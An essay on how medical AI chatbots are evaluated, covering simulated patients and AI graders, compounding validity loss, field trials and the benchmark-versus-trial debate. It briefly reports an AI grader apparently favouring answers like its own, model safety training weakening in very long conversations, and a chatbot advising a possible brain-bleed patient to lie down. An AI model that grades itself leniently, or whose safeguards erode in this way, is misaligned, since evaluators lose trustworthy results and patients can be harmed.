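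The tiers also have no equivalent of Weidinger's third layer. A trial might show that cautious advice helps individual patients, but not what happens to emergency departments when millions of people follow it. Bean and colleagues found no significant sign that the models made people more cautious, but they recommend watching for this effect as use grows.

### Simulated users and automated graders in a chain

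Developers often save money by using AI for several parts of a test. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) describes a test of an emergency triage tool built on GPT-5.2, in which GPT-5.2 also played the patient and judged the results. People separately evaluated 40 of the cases. That check matters because a model may describe symptoms in the way that is easiest for it to interpret, then give high marks to answers that resemble its own.

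In August 2026, Caban, in *Measurement Without Validity*, analysed how such errors compound. The model has three factors, each between 0 and 1:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how well the tasks represent the ability the test is meant to measure. V₂ is how closely results with simulated users agree with results with real ones. V₃ is how closely the grader agrees with an independent human standard. If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% is left, even though each stage alone keeps at least 70%.

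For τ-bench, Caban estimates V₁ at 0.62, because an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The estimate for V₂ is 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a test that looks acceptable on average may be less valid for some groups. (The figures for V₂ come from retail tasks, so they don't describe quite the same test as V₁.)

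Caban gives no value for V₃ because τ-bench grades with a fixed rule, which always gives the same answer the same grade. Such a rule can still be consistently wrong. A rule that checks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". Language models that grade answers can disagree with people, but researchers often don't measure how much. Of the 55 evaluation papers Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders.

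Caban presents the formula as a conceptual model, not a theorem. The formula assumes that the errors at each stage are independent, and a pipeline that uses one company's models throughout may do worse because those models share biases. But errors can cancel out. A simulated patient who is too helpful might raise a score by ten points, and a grader who is too strict might lower it by ten. The score would then be right by accident, so the formula is more useful as a warning than as a way to correct a result.

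The proposed remedy is more useful than the formula. Before relying on simulated users, a developer would run at least 50 of the same tasks with real people and check whether the AI succeeds about equally often with both. Caban wants separate results for different groups of users and an agreement score of at least 0.70, but acknowledges that this threshold is a convention. The developer would also repeat the check for each new kind of task, since a simulator that imitates airline customers well may imitate frightened patients poorly.

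### Why evidence from real use is hard to get

*Cost and ethics approval.* Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that approval, recruitment and coordination make human studies much slower and more expensive than benchmarks. Bean and colleagues' trial shows that time can be a bigger obstacle than money. They paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total, and collected the data in under eight weeks, but the results appeared almost 16 months later. A shared platform and a standing pool of volunteers would help, and an ethics committee could approve one protocol for a series of similar low-risk trials. Trials with real patients would still need their own approval and supervision.

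Test subjects can differ from real users. The participants in Bean and colleagues' trial weren't ill. Someone with a real headache would know more about it than a scenario can describe, but might also be too frightened or unwell to explain it clearly, so it is unclear whether real patients would do better or worse. The best solution is to randomise people who already need the service. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) did this with people preparing for a clinic visit. All three groups used the same interface in Google's health app, and only the instructions given to the AI differed. Even then, trial volunteers may be more patient or better with technology than other users.

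People's behaviour can change as they learn to use a system, so a person's first conversation with a chatbot may be a poor guide to the fiftieth. Kulveit and colleagues cite evidence that trust in AI teammates tends to decline over time because people overestimate them at first. But a radiologist who rarely sees a tool make a mistake may come to trust it too much. Researchers therefore have to measure the same people repeatedly. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients kept diaries that included their reasons for consulting a language model, the conversations themselves and any visits to a doctor. Diaries can show how habits develop, although keeping one may make people think more carefully than they otherwise would.

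*Model updates can make old evidence out of date.* *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes the trial of AI Consult, the tool that advised staff in 16 Kenyan clinics. The trial enrolled patients from April to July 2025. The tool ran on GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026), and OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the results appeared in June 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken anything, and deciding in advance what would trigger a reassessment.

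Some evidence from a trial is still useful after the model is replaced. The incomplete opening messages in Bean and colleagues' trial are evidence about people, so a developer could send the same messages to a new model and see whether it asks for the missing details. This test wouldn't show how people would respond to the model's questions, so a large change in the model's behaviour should lead to a new trial with people.

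Disasters can be too rare to observe in a study. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested models on 300 patient messages, only 26 of which were emergencies. The leading models never severely underestimated urgency, but zero such errors in 26 emergencies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. ReachMD reports that in the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it. According to epocrates, a trial in such a setting would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest improvement. Epocrates suggests that future trials measure the quality of care instead.

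That would need fewer patients, but better care on paper doesn't always mean fewer harmed patients. Devex reports that an earlier study of almost 40,000 visits to the same clinic network found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. The later trial found no significant change in treatment failure. Either the benefit was too small to detect among 9,691 patients, or most of the errors the tool prevented would not have led to treatment failure. The best available approach is to deliberately test many emergencies, search records of real use for near misses, and fix any failure that would be unacceptable even once. For a disaster that could harm thousands of people at once, the operator also needs to limit what the system can do before someone stops it.

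Evidence of how a system behaves in use can be split between its developer, deployer and user. Neumann and Singh give the example of a company's mental health chatbot in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside AI service classifies the situation as a crisis, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. The companies that run the database, the classifier and the language model each see only their own part, and the employee sees only the reply.

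The manufacturer has the tool's test results and version history, the hospital department has the waiting times, and another hospital may know whether the patient recovered. The purchase contract could require the manufacturer to announce updates and share the tool's logs, and the hospital to report missed bleeds. A named person would then combine these records as part of the hospital's organisational assurance. An outside evaluator can also test the whole system as users experience it, including its memory, filters and connected tools, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute advises. Such a test may show that the system fails but not which part is responsible, so Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace how the parts affect one another. Confidentiality rules can make that difficult.

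### The case for cheap tests and the case for field evidence

Defenders of standalone tests can accept everything that Bean and colleagues found. A benchmark is cheap and easy to repeat, puts no patient at risk, and can include thousands of rare cases. Kulveit and colleagues, who want far more testing with people, still say that a self-driving car needs thorough testing by itself. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute also reports the argument that some outputs are harmful in themselves, so the developer can prevent them most efficiently before release. The earlier example of instructions for making a nerve agent fits this argument.

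Cheap tests can also be improved. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) describes a benchmark that requires an AI to question a simulated patient instead of reading a complete case. On 60 difficult cases, trainee doctors made the right diagnosis 48% of the time and language models 27%. Multiple-choice questions would have hidden this weakness, and the researchers recommend such interactive tests as a step before costly human studies. *Sense and Sensitivity* also found without a trial that AI advice was unstable, although it took real users to show that a change of wording could lead an AI to advise someone with a possible brain bleed to lie down in a dark room. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that human experiments first establish which AI behaviours affect people, and that developers then build cheap tests for those behaviours.

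Critics reply that developers can turn a problem into a test only after someone has found it. The Knight essay warns that making components less hazardous one by one may not reduce actual harm. It gives the example of people whose conversations with chatbots were so long that the models' safety training became less effective. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which improving an AI's standalone accuracy could make it less useful to the team, because people found it harder to predict.

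Monitoring after release would reveal some of these problems, but it has drawbacks that a trial can avoid. The first people harmed are members of the public who didn't agree to take part in a test, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether the AI caused the harm. A developer who knows the monitoring will happen may also take less care before release. A gradual release with a randomised comparison group reduces these drawbacks, provided someone has the authority to stop the release.

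The two sides disagree less if cheap tests are used only to rule systems out. If a medical chatbot misses most emergencies even when it has all the facts, developers don't need a trial to know that it shouldn't be released to the public. If it recognises all of them, it should still go through a human trial before release. The two sides still disagree about systems that pass the cheap tests, and about how often developers have to repeat the expensive ones when they change the model.

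### A comparison that could settle it

Bean and colleagues tested three models, which is too few to show whether standalone scores rank systems correctly. Researchers could compare about 30 medical chatbots, including several versions of the same product. Each would get a standalone score, a score with simulated patients and a score from a trial with 400 people. The trial scores would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Paying the 12,000 participants £2.25 each would cost £27,000.

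The researchers would then follow each chatbot in real use. Doctors would review the records of a random sample of consenting users and count how many of those with an urgent condition sought care in time. That would cost far more than the trials. The chatbots would also need similar groups of users, ideally by random assignment, because otherwise a product used mainly by healthy young adults would look safer than one used by older people.

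Developers normally release only systems that do well on benchmarks, and a group of systems with nearly equal scores would make any benchmark look like a poor predictor. The researchers would therefore have to include some weaker systems. A clinician would check these systems' advice before it reached the patient and record what the chatbot would have said. The researchers could compare the quality of this advice, but not what patients would have done with it. Thirty systems would also give only a rough answer, since an observed correlation of 0.5 between test and field results would be compatible with a true one from about 0.2 to 0.7.

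If the standalone scores predicted the field results about as well as the human trials did, developers could save those trials for new kinds of product and rely on cheap standalone tests for updates. If only the human trials predicted the field results, a regulator would have good reason to require a trial before release and after any major change. If neither did, the money would be better spent on gradual release, monitoring and a quick way to withdraw a system that is doing harm.
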